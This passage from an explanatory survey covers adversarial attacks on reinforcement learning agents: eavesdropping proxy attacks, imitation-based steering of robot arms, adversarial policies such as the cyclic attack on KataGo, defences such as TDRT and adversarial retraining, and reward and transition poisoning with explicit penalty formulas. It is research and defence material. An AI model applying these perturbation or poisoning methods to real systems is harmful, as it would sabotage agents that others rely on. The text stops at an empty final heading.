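The regret is close to the 488 to 491 that the white-box attacker achieved, so lacking the parameters seems to make little difference in CartPole. CartPole has only two actions, and the worse one is usually the action the victim did not choose, so an attacker barely needs Q-values to find it. The regret figures assume that every perturbation works. With 1,000 observed steps, the attacker forced about ten actions on the DQN agent in an episode of about 14 steps, while real FGSM perturbations changed only three actions in 500.

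Behzadan and Hsu suggest that an agent could make itself harder to copy by choosing randomly among actions with similar Q-values. They did not test this defence.

### Snooping attacks

Inkawhich and colleagues describe an eavesdropper that can alter the victim's observations but can never run the victim's environment. An eavesdropper that reads only states does not know the victim's goal, or even how many actions the victim has.

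Without the environment, the attacker cannot train a surrogate by trial and error. Inkawhich and colleagues instead train a proxy on a related prediction task, chosen to fit the signals available:

- With states alone, the proxy predicts the next frame. It does not receive the victim's action, but the action affects the next frame, so the proxy has to learn something about how the victim behaves.
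- With states and rewards, the proxy predicts the value of a state. The attacker waits for the episode to end and labels each state with the discounted rewards that followed it.
- With states and actions, the proxy predicts the victim's action, as an image classifier predicts a label.

An attacker who reads all three signals can use any of these proxies. As with FGSM on a policy, the attacker treats the proxy's prediction as the correct label. For the next-frame and value proxies, the attacker adds a small constant, because the difference between a prediction and itself is zero and gives no gradient.

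### Why a different task might be enough

A network that predicts frames and a network that chooses actions have different outputs, so it isn't obvious that one perturbation should fool both. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that the two networks only need to use the input in similar ways. In mathematical terms, the proxy's gradient should roughly match the victim's up to a scaling constant c:

∇ₓJ_proxy ≈ c ∇ₓJ_victim

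With an L∞ limit, even the relative sizes of the gradients do not matter. The CartPole policy used earlier to illustrate FGSM gives its four readings the weights 0.5, 1, 8 and 2. Suppose a proxy gives them the weights 2, 1, 3 and 5. FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, which are all positive in both networks, so both produce the same perturbation. With an L2 limit, the proxy's perturbation would be weaker against the victim because it would change the less important readings too much and the most important one too little.

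The attacker cannot check this match without the victim's gradients. Inkawhich and colleagues checked for it afterwards by mapping which parts of the screen affected each network's output in Seaquest, a submarine game. The action proxy's map was most similar to the victim's. The value proxy depended less on the submarine and more on the objects around it, while the next-frame proxy responded to anything that moved.

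### What the eavesdropper achieved

The tests used DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise was enough to harm ordinary agents, so Inkawhich and colleagues first trained the victims to tolerate it. This answers the objection from Zhao and colleagues. They did not train their own victims this way, which may explain why noise did so well in their tests.

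For comparison, a second attacker had access to the environment and trained a surrogate with the same algorithm and architecture as the victim. Both attackers perturbed every observation.

| Signals read | What the proxy predicts | Damage compared with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| States | Next frame | Generally less, but about the same in Breakout |
| States and rewards | Value | Generally needed a larger ε to do the same damage |
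| States and actions | Action | About the same in all four games |

Losing access to the environment therefore weakened the attack only slightly if the attacker could see the victim's actions, and more if it could not. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the Breakout result to the game's predictability. The current frame and the paddle's movement determine what comes next, whereas the other games contain objects that the victim doesn't control. The value proxy's task was harder because rewards are rare and vary a lot.

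Environment access may still be useful even though the action proxy matched the surrogate, because the attacker with the surrogate had never observed the victim. The eavesdropper trained each proxy for 2.5 million iterations and replaced its 100,000 recorded steps after every 30 passes through them. If each iteration used one batch of 64 steps, the eavesdropper needed about 5.3 million steps, or roughly four days of play at 15 decisions per second. An attacker with both the environment and the recordings might do better than an attacker with only one of them.

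Inkawhich and colleagues also tried an iterative version of the attack, which refines each perturbation in several steps. It transferred no better than the single-step version and often appeared to do worse. They suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem for surrogates.

An eavesdropper who reads all three signals can also choose when to attack. The attacker trains another next-frame model that takes the action as an input. This model predicts the frame that would follow each possible action, and the value proxy scores each predicted frame. The attacker then applies Lin and colleagues' timing rule to these scores instead of to the victim's Q-values.

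Over 30,000 steps, this rule did much more damage than attacking at random moments, but less than timing attacks with a surrogate. A surrogate learns from trying many actions, while the value proxy learns only from the results of the victim's own choices.

All of this evidence comes from four Atari games, with ten episodes per setting in the main tests. The attacker also altered the frames after the game's software had processed them. A camera on a real vehicle would produce much more varied images.

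### Steering the victim with demonstrations

The attacks so far mostly aim to lower the victim's return. Yamabe and colleagues instead use imitation to make the victim copy behaviour the attacker has demonstrated. Their attacker needs to run the victim in its environment, but doesn't need the victim's parameters or a reward function for the target behaviour.

One network chooses the false states. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell the victim's behaviour from the demonstrations. It estimates D(s, a), the probability that a state and action came from the attacked victim. The attacker receives the reward

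−log D(s, a)

and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to increase it. If the discriminator is 90% sure that a pair came from the victim, the attacker earns about 0.1. If it cannot tell, the attacker earns about 0.7. The attacker therefore learns to choose false states that make the victim behave as in the demonstrations.

In the no-box version, the discriminator receives the current and next states instead of a state and an action, so the attacker can use demonstrations that contain only states, without the victim's actions.

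Yamabe and colleagues tested both versions on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, arranged in opposing pairs. For example, they took an agent trained to open a window and tried to make it close the window instead. The state has 39 numbers, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3 after rescaling. The table shows how often each attack completed the attacker's task, including the average over all ten tasks.

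| Attack | Access to the victim | Knowledge of the target behaviour | Average | Close window | Lock door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | White-box | Target policy | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| PA-AD | White-box | Reward function | 39% | 82% | 4% |
| Learned attack (2021) | Black-box | Reward function | 58% | 100% | 46% |
| Imitation, actions visible | Black-box | Demonstrations | 58% | 72% | 50% |
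| Imitation, actions hidden | No-box | Demonstrations | 55% | 74% | 42% |
| Random noise | None | None | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Hiding the victim's actions reduced the attacker's success by only three percentage points on average. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the robot arm's deterministic mechanics, which let the attacker learn enough from the next state. The attacks never made the victim open a drawer and rarely made it open a window, because those behaviours were too different from anything it normally did.

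The white-box attacks did worse, but a white-box attacker could also run the black-box attacks, so the table compares particular methods rather than the value of knowing the victim's parameters. One of the white-box methods, targeted PGD, matches the target policy's action at each step without planning ahead.

Access to the victim's parameters mattered much more when the victim learned from images. In a small maze, the attacker tried to raise the return of a deliberately undertrained agent from 0.37 towards the target policy's 0.96. PA-AD, with white-box access, raised it to 0.92, while the imitation attack reached only 0.48. When the agent received its coordinates instead of an image, the imitation attack reached 0.94. PA-AD was designed for inputs as large as images, but it needs the victim's gradients. The imitation attack's success on the robot arm is therefore weak evidence that it would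 work on camera-based agents.

Yamabe and colleagues compare the undertrained agents to a car whose owner has limited its speed for safety. On Hopper, their attack raised an undertrained agent's return from 1,405 to 3,198, so the adversarial regret was negative.

### What "no-box" still requires

Even the no-box attacker trains on the real victim in its environment. Training took about six hours on one high-end graphics processor. An attacker with a private copy of the victim could train unnoticed, but one attacking another person's robot would have to interfere with it throughout training.

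The attacker also needs demonstrations of the target behaviour. In their main experiments, Yamabe and colleagues used 20 episodes from a policy fully trained on the target task. They suggest that an attacker could instead perform the behaviour by hand. Four episodes worked about as well as 20, but a single episode did worse. They did not test an attacker without access to the environment, so their results do not show how much that access helps the attack succeed.

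### Defending against a chosen behaviour

Defences designed to protect the victim's return did little to stop this attack. When the attacker wanted the window closed, the best attack scored 4,505 points on the attacker's task against an undefended agent, 4,270 against an agent trained with ATLA, and 4,261 against RAD-PPO, which trains for low regret. SA-PPO, which discourages any change in the policy's actions, cut the score to 485.

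SA-PPO's penalty can also make the agent worse at its own task. Yamabe and colleagues therefore propose time-discounted robust training (TDRT), which adds the penalty

Σ γᵗ max KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | ŝₜ))

where the maximum is over the permitted false states ŝₜ. The KL divergence measures how much a false state changes the victim's action probabilities. The factor γᵗ makes early steps count most: with γ = 0.99, a change at step 100 has only 37% of the weight of the same change at the start. The reason for this is a theorem that bounds the attacker's gain by a similarly weighted sum. An early deviation can affect everything that follows.

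TDRT cut the attacker's score on the window task to 482, about the same as SA-PPO did. Across the ten tasks, TDRT's return without an attack was on average 28% higher than SA-PPO's, but two large improvements account for much of this, and the median improvement was about 13%.

On the task where the attacker wanted a drawer closed, TDRT's unattacked return was nearly double SA-PPO's (4,237 versus 2,156), but the best attack scored 4,860 against TDRT and only 4 against SA-PPO. On the handle-pressing task, Yamabe and colleagues' summary gives 1,928 as the best attack score against TDRT, but their full results include an attack that scored 4,067. Attacks on undefended agents scored 4,760 and 4,726 on these two tasks, so TDRT offered little protection on either.

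## Attacks by another agent in the same environment

Anyone can walk or drive in front of a self-driving car, but few outsiders could tamper with the data inside it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a pedestrian's movements change what the car's camera records, though only in physically possible ways. The pedestrian can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's market data but can't alter anyone else's orders.

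An adversarial policy controls another agent in the victim's environment and is trained to make the victim fail. The agent's actions create true observations to which the victim responds badly, without falsifying any signal. The attack needs no limit such as ε, because the rules of the environment already restrict what the attacker can do.

### How a game becomes a learning problem

In a two-player game, write a for the attacker's action, b for the victim's, and P(s, a, b, s′) for the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′. If the victim's policy π is frozen, meaning that it no longer changes, the attacker faces the transition function

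P_attacker(s, a, s′) = Σ π(b | s) P(s, a, b, s′)

where the sum is over the victim's possible actions. As in the SA-MDP, the victim becomes part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can use a standard algorithm such as PPO. The attacker doesn't need to know π, only to play against the victim and observe what happens.

Suppose a goalkeeper is attacking a penalty kicker. Both pick left or right at the same moment, and the goalkeeper saves the shot if the picks match. If the kicker picks each side half the time, no goalkeeper can save more than 50% of shots. But if the kicker follows a fixed policy of shooting left 70% of the time, a goalkeeper who learns by trial and error will soon dive left every time and save 70%. This 20-percentage-point difference is the kicker's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does than it would if both sides played perfectly.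 Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, but every adversarial policy researchers find gives a lower bound.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because owners of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then stop changing it. A kicker who kept learning would stop favouring the left, and the goalkeeper's training would go out of date.

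They also restrict their study to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative task, a teammate can make even the best policy fail. If two robots are carrying a table and one lets go, the table falls however well the other holds it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making one member of a team act at random severely raised the team's failure rate. An attack that takes over a teammate may therefore succeed partly because the team has lost that member's help. That paper's own attacker controls a neutral third party instead. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) requires the adversarial policy to be a best response to some possible partner, which excludes attackers who simply sabotage a shared task.

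### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained and published. The robots had learned over 680 million to 1,360 million steps of self-play, in which an agent practises against old versions of its opponent. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. In the other games, a kicker faces a goalkeeper, or two robots wrestle.

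The attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and received a reward only at the end of each game. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

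In a two-player game, an agent's return can only be measured against an opponent, so the baseline for adversarial regret is its return against a normal opponent. If a win is worth 1 point, the runner's average return falls from 0.53 against a normal opponent to 0.14 against the adversary, a regret of 0.39.

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" version that couldn't see what the blocker was doing. They replaced its readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical start. The table shows how often each blocker won.

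| Blocker | Against the ordinary runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking the blocker from the runner's observations makes the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost perfect against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. Masking is useful for testing how the attack works, but it isn't a defence because a runner that ignores its opponent loses to ordinary blockers.

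Blockers that moved at random or did nothing beat the runner less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win that game. But in the penalty game, the same simple opponents won 30% to 50% of the time.

The attack depended on how much freedom the game gave the attacker. A humanoid wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. The adversary did much worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes only 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, compared with 24 for humanoids. The two kinds of robot also differ in stability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of observing fewer numbers. The result for You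 Shall Not Pass comes from a single published runner.

Retraining the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the runner trained against both the adversary and a normal blocker, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. The retraining may have fixed the original confusion but left an ordinary physical weakness.

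### IMAP: exploring for weaknesses

An attacker that learns only whether it won has little to guide it early in training. With PPO, it explores by adding random variation to its actions, and it may settle on the first trick that works. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, developed IMAP (Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy) to search more widely. The attacker maximises

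J = J_attack + τ J_explore

where J_attack is minus the victim's success rate, J_explore is a bonus for exploration, and τ sets the weight of the bonus.

The paper tests four bonuses for the attacker. "State coverage" rewards it for visiting many different states in its current games, while "policy coverage" rewards it for reaching states that have been rare across all its games so far. "Risk" rewards it for drawing the victim towards a chosen state, such as the victim's starting position. "Divergence" rewards it for acting differently from its own past policies. The attacker judges how rare a state is by its distance from similar states in its records, and a state far from all the others earns a large bonus.

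A bonus can also distract the attacker from winning. Zheng and colleagues therefore set the bonus's weight to τ = 1/(1 + λ) and raise λ whenever the attack becomes less effective. λ starts at 0, so τ starts at 1. If the victim's success rate then rises by 0.1 and the step size is 5, λ rises to 0.5 and τ falls to 0.67.

IMAP also doesn't need the victim's reward. A walking robot's training reward may include penalties for using too much force, which an outsider wouldn't know. Zheng and colleagues replace it with a signal that is 1 if the victim completes its task and 0 otherwise. This changes little in a zero-sum game, because the attacker already knows who won, and Gleave and colleagues also used only the result. It matters more when the victim acts alone and the attacker falsifies its observations, which IMAP can also do. On a walking task, the learned attack from 2021, given only a success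 signal, lowered the victim's score from 0.95 to 0.85, while IMAP with the risk bonus lowered it to −0.04. But the risk bonus had no effect on a HalfCheetah task where the policy-coverage bonus cut the score from 0.98 to 0.04, so an attacker may have to try several bonuses.

Zheng and colleagues raised the attacker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 60% with the earlier method to 84% with policy coverage, and in the penalty game from 47% to 57%. But the 60% comes from their own reproduction of the earlier method, for which Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% in the best of five training runs. IMAP may find a good attack more reliably, but these figures don't show that it finds a stronger one.

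The IMAP blocker also behaved differently, staying on its feet and intercepting the runner, which Zheng and colleagues call a natural blocking skill. It may have won partly by blocking better, and a win rate can't separate that from confusing the runner. Testing it against a masked runner, which can't observe the blocker, could separate the two.

### The attack on KataGo

The robots played their games worse than people do, so their failures might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

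KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also runs a tree search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

In self-play, a program searches as if its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. This can make an attacker miss good traps. Suppose a trap works only if the opponent ignores a threat, which the attacker's own network would do 1% of the time and KataGo's network 90% of the time. An ordinary search would reject the trap, even though it would usually work against KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use the attacker's network on the attacker's turns and sample moves from KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. This treats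 KataGo as if it played without search. A more exact version simulates KataGo's full search, but multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits.

The attacker's network started from random parameters and trained on games against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It faced early versions of KataGo first, then later ones, then the latest one with more and more search.

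The first attack exploited the scoring rules. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, so the territory didn't count under the rules for computer Go. KataGo passed without removing them, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

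A second attacker, trained against this patched version, found the cyclic attack. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

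The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is not a good Go player. *Human games* describes how Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it convincingly. The test was slightly unfair to the attacker because its search modelled Wang as KataGo. Still, KataGo beats the best professionals but lost to a program that a novice beat, which shows that the attacker exploits a particular weakness in KataGo.

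### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the same attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, but these programs often played different moves.

People adapted the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's game records and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server that the researchers didn't run. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly win. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that cyclic positions rarely occur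 in human games but a simple strategy can produce them reliably.

### Does "black-box" fit?

Gleave and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker sees the victim's actions but not its parameters. Wang and colleagues call theirs gray-box because the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and read the resulting probabilities. Both attacks fit the broad definition of black-box, although they require very different levels of access.

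| Attacker | Access during the attacker's training | Access during the match |
|---|---|---|
| Robot opponents, including IMAP | Unlimited games against the frozen victim, with their results | The state of the game |
| Cyclic attacker | Unlimited games against KataGo, queries to its network, and older versions of it | The board, plus queries to the network before each move |
| Human player | Records of the cyclic attacker's games | The board |

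None of these attackers needed to read or alter the victim's training signals. The first two needed interaction access and a working copy of the victim, which is easy to get for KataGo because its code and parameters are public. Public parameters also make white-box attacks possible, but the attack on KataGo doesn't use white-box methods.

The human player, Pelrine, needed much less. He beat the public bot by learning from an attack on another copy of KataGo. Keeping a program's parameters secret may therefore not protect it if a similar program is public. But Pelrine needed the game records from that attack, and producing them took a great many games against a copy of KataGo and queries to its network.

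### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, a new version playing with only 32 visits had won all 50 of its games against the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different cyclic attack to win 47% of games against that version playing with 4,096 visits.

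Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The third defence was a new program that used a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large rings. The new program reached the level of top human players when it used enough search.

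They then trained new attackers against each program:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
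| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in order to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Training the attacker took about 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

Every defence failed against some new attacker, but the nine-round defence made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the program's computing, was nearly useless once the program had 4,096 visits. Even when the program had only 512 visits, the attacker won just 13% of games without its own search, so it relied on querying the victim during play. The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a likely cause. An agent that practises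 only against itself may never learn to handle a plan that it would not try.

In that study, defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as retraining the victim. Attackers that are more varied and take less computing to train might therefore produce a better defence. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while attackers train against it, instead of freezing it.

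### A special vulnerability, or inexperience?

A match in July 2026 gives a sense of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He won the deciding game, in which KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move, by avoiding fights and securing territory. Professionals with the same advantage had previously lost heavily. Pelrine, by contrast, won after giving KataGo nine stones. The versions and time limits differed, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

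The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* cites such human victories as a reason to doubt that Go programs are superhuman at all. KataGo's creator, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences, KataGo's developer attributes the cyclic attack's success mainly to KataGo's inexperience with such positions. Fights between large groups vary widely with the size of the groups, the spaces inside them and the order of moves. Self-play covers the normal kinds well but rarely produces rings, so KataGo has many separate flaws in cyclic positions. An attacker stops searching once it has found one or two of them, which would explain why each retrained version lost to another variant of the attack.

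The same comment gives a different explanation for the gift attack. The shape involved is fairly common in real games, where it is usually harmless. The rule against repetition almost never affects the best move, and KataGo's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does. KataGo seems to have learned a generalisation that is nearly always right.

Inexperience only partly explains why victims lose to these attacks. After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo had played a great many games against cyclic attackers, yet it still lost to rings that differed slightly in size or in the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's failure to apply what it learned about one ring to another is a separate weakness. In the robot games, the runner easily beat blockers that moved at random or lay still, though neither resembled a normal opponent.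 The adversarial blocker won by finding particular positions that made the runner fall.

The rarity of a losing position also offers little protection, because an attacker can try to create that position in every game. Suppose a ring appears in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses every such game. Fixing the flaw would raise its ordinary win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so self-play provides almost no training signal to correct it.

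## Poisoning rewards and environments

An attacker who can interfere with training may be able to choose what the victim learns, whereas KataGo's attackers had to find flaws that its training had left. The attacker can stop interfering once the victim has learned the behaviour, because it is then part of the victim's policy.

In most of this research, the attacker wants the victim to adopt a target policy, π_tgt, at the lowest possible cost. If rₜ is the true reward at step t and r̂ₜ is the reward the victim receives, the cost is

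C = Σ |rₜ − r̂ₜ|

The sum counts one change of 10 the same as 100 changes of 0.1, so some researchers also limit the largest single change.

### Why good learners are cheap to steer

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions 10,000 times. The good action gives a reward of 0.7, and the target action, which the attacker wants the learner to choose, gives 0.5. The attacker could lower the good action's reported reward to 0.3 or raise the target action's to 0.9. Either change puts the target action ahead by 0.2, so the learner soon settles on it. But the learner has to test both actions to find out which is better, and it tries the good one 200 times.

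Cutting the good action's reward changes 200 rewards by 0.4 each, a total of 80. Raising the target action's reward changes the other 9,800 by 0.4 each, a total of 3,920. The cut needs less total change because the attacker alters rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy. It makes the victim lose about 1,920 points of true reward. This loss is the victim's adversarial regret, assuming it would have tried the worse action 200 times without the attack.

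The same reasoning applies to every no-regret learner, because its average regret is guaranteed to tend to zero on the rewards it receives, even if they are false. Under the false rewards, each try of the good action adds 0.2 to the learner's regret. If its total regret after T rounds is 0.4√T, it tries the good action 2√T times, or 200 times in 10,000 rounds and 2,000 times in a million. The attacker's total cost rises from 80 to 800, but the cost per round falls from 0.008 to 0.0008. A learner that chose at random forever would cost the attacker 2,000 in the first 10,000 rounds and would never adopt the target policy.

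### Altering a known environment

When actions have later consequences, the attacker must account for them too. The delivery robot from earlier earns 5 in the corridor, 10 for going straight on the bridge and −20 for turning there. To make it cross the bridge and turn, the attacker has to make both alternatives look worse than −20. Subtracting slightly more than 25 from the corridor reward and slightly more than 30 from the reward for going straight is enough. The robot then learns the worst route, and the attacker doesn't have to change any rewards while the robot follows it.

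Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out such penalties for tasks that never end, in which the victim maximises its average reward per step. Their attacker knows the true rewards and transitions but not the victim's learning algorithm. The target policy has to beat every other policy by a margin ε (here a difference in average reward, not the size of a perturbation). With 100 states and two actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the 100 "neighbours" that differ from the target policy in a single state. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

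χ(s, a) = max(0, (ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ′)

where ρ is the average reward of the target policy, ρ′ is that of the neighbour that takes a in s, and μ′ is the share of its time that the neighbour spends in s. In the two-action example, μ′ is 1 and a margin of 0.2 gives χ = 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same cut as before. If the neighbour spent only a tenth of its time in s, the penalty would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect on its average.

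The right measure of cost depends on how the victim learns. A victim may plan its whole policy from a finished table of rewards, in which case the attacker alters the table once. The cost is then a norm of the changes, and Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cheapest attack satisfies

(α/2) · max χ ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ‖

where α measures how much the next-state probabilities overlap between different states and actions. In their four-state test environment, α works out at 0.1. For the L∞ norm, the upper bound is therefore 20 times the lower one, which leaves the true cost quite uncertain.

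An attack that keeps the largest change in the reward table small can still require a large total change against a victim that learns by trial and error. In the two-action example, the attacker could cut the good action's reward by 0.2 and raise the target action's by 0.2, which makes the largest change in the table 0.2 instead of 0.4. But the attacker would then have to change the reward by 0.2 in every round, for a total of 2,000, compared with 80 for cutting only the good action's reward. Rakhsha and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked a no-regret algorithm called UCRL. Attacks that left the target actions alone forced the target policy with an average change per round that shrank over time, while the total change the other attacks made grew in proportion to time.

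### Altering the transitions

An attacker can leave the rewards alone and change the transitions so that departing from the target policy is more likely to lead the victim to a bad state. In the construction of Rakhsha and colleagues (2020), every action that departs from the target policy leads more often to the lowest-value state. The cost of the attack is the total change in the next-state probabilities.

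Reward poisoning always works in this setting, because the attacker can make the false rewards as large as necessary, but transition poisoning may be impossible. For example, if every state gave the same reward, no change to the transitions could make one policy better than another. In the four-state environment, transition poisoning became impossible when the required margin exceeded 0.85. It also took longer to compute. With 100 states, finding a small change to the transitions took 157 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the rewards.

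Some poisoning attacks follow a fixed plan regardless of the victim's progress. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker models the victim's learning as a separate decision process and uses deep reinforcement learning to find an efficient attack. Adapting to the victim's current Q-values can make the attack exponentially faster, but reading those values requires much more access than reading states and actions.

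### Using the victims to explore

An attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot calculate the penalties directly. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an attack called U2 for this situation. It targets learners that train one after another in the same environment, as many copies of a virtual assistant might. The attacker can read each state, action and true reward, and can replace every reward, but doesn't initially know the environment or the learning algorithm.

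U2 begins by replacing every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1. This makes all actions equally good, but a learner can detect that only by trying them. If it hardly ever tried some action, it would also neglect that action in an environment where it had a higher reward, and so miss the best policy there. A learner that reliably finds good policies therefore has to try every action in every state. The attacker records the true rewards and transitions as the victims explore, so it doesn't need interaction access.

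The attacker uses these records to work out a range of plausible environments and chooses penalties large enough for all of them. Exploring for longer narrows the range and allows smaller penalties, but it also requires falsifying more rewards. U2 stops exploring once every penalty is guaranteed to be at most a chosen amount m above the ideal one, then attacks all the remaining learners.

Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) prove that U2's average attack cost comes close to that of an attacker who knows the environment from the start. The number of learners used for exploration grows only with the logarithm of the total, so with enough learners, exploration adds a negligible amount to the average. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that every policy visits all of them, and that the learners are accurate enough. They did not test U2 in experiments.

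The exploration phase would also be easy to notice, because the first learners receive rewards unrelated to their actions. Rakhsha and colleagues' example of an attacker with little knowledge is a seller who posts fake reviews to promote a product. This seller could alter some of a shopping site's rewards, but probably couldn't read and replace all of them, as U2 requires.

### Deep learners

Deep reinforcement learning agents face too many states for an attacker to estimate the value of each one. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) describes an attack on deep agents that learn a policy directly. The attack works without knowledge of the environment, but the attacker still has to know the victim's learning algorithm, according to Xu and Singh in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

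Xu and Singh use a much simpler rule that requires neither. The attacker reports

r̂ = r − Δ · d(a, π_tgt(s))

where d is the distance between the victim's action and the target policy's action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is the largest penalty. If the actions are separate choices, such as left and right, the victim loses Δ for any wrong action. If they are continuous, such as the force on a joint, the penalty shrinks as the victim gets closer to the target, which shows it the direction in which to improve. The attacker has to read the state and the action, but can subtract the penalty without knowing the true reward.

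They tested the attack on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and on HalfCheetah. With a large enough Δ, the victims mostly took actions close to the target policy's. When Δ was too small, the victims sometimes behaved almost as they would have without the attack, because the true rewards still favoured another policy. The total cost did not always rise with Δ, since a victim facing larger penalties may incur fewer of them.

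Xu and Singh also tried rewarding the target actions while penalising the others. With Δ = 3 in MountainCar, this would change rewards by a total of 720,000 over the 240,000 training steps. Penalties alone would change them by 36,000 if the victim departed from the target on 5% of steps. When both attacks had the same fixed budget for changing rewards, the one that also gave rewards used it up early. The victim then kept taking the target actions, received their true rewards and corrected its mistake. A victim that had only received penalties rarely went back to the penalised actions, so it took much longer to discover that they were good.

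Individual changes to the rewards can be large even when the total change is small. MountainCar normally gives a reward of −1 per step, so a reward of −4 would stand out to anyone who checked. The attacker also needs a target policy before the attack starts. Xu and Singh obtained their more skilful target policies by training agents in the environment, which requires interaction access even though the attack itself does not.

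### Changing the terrain or the wind

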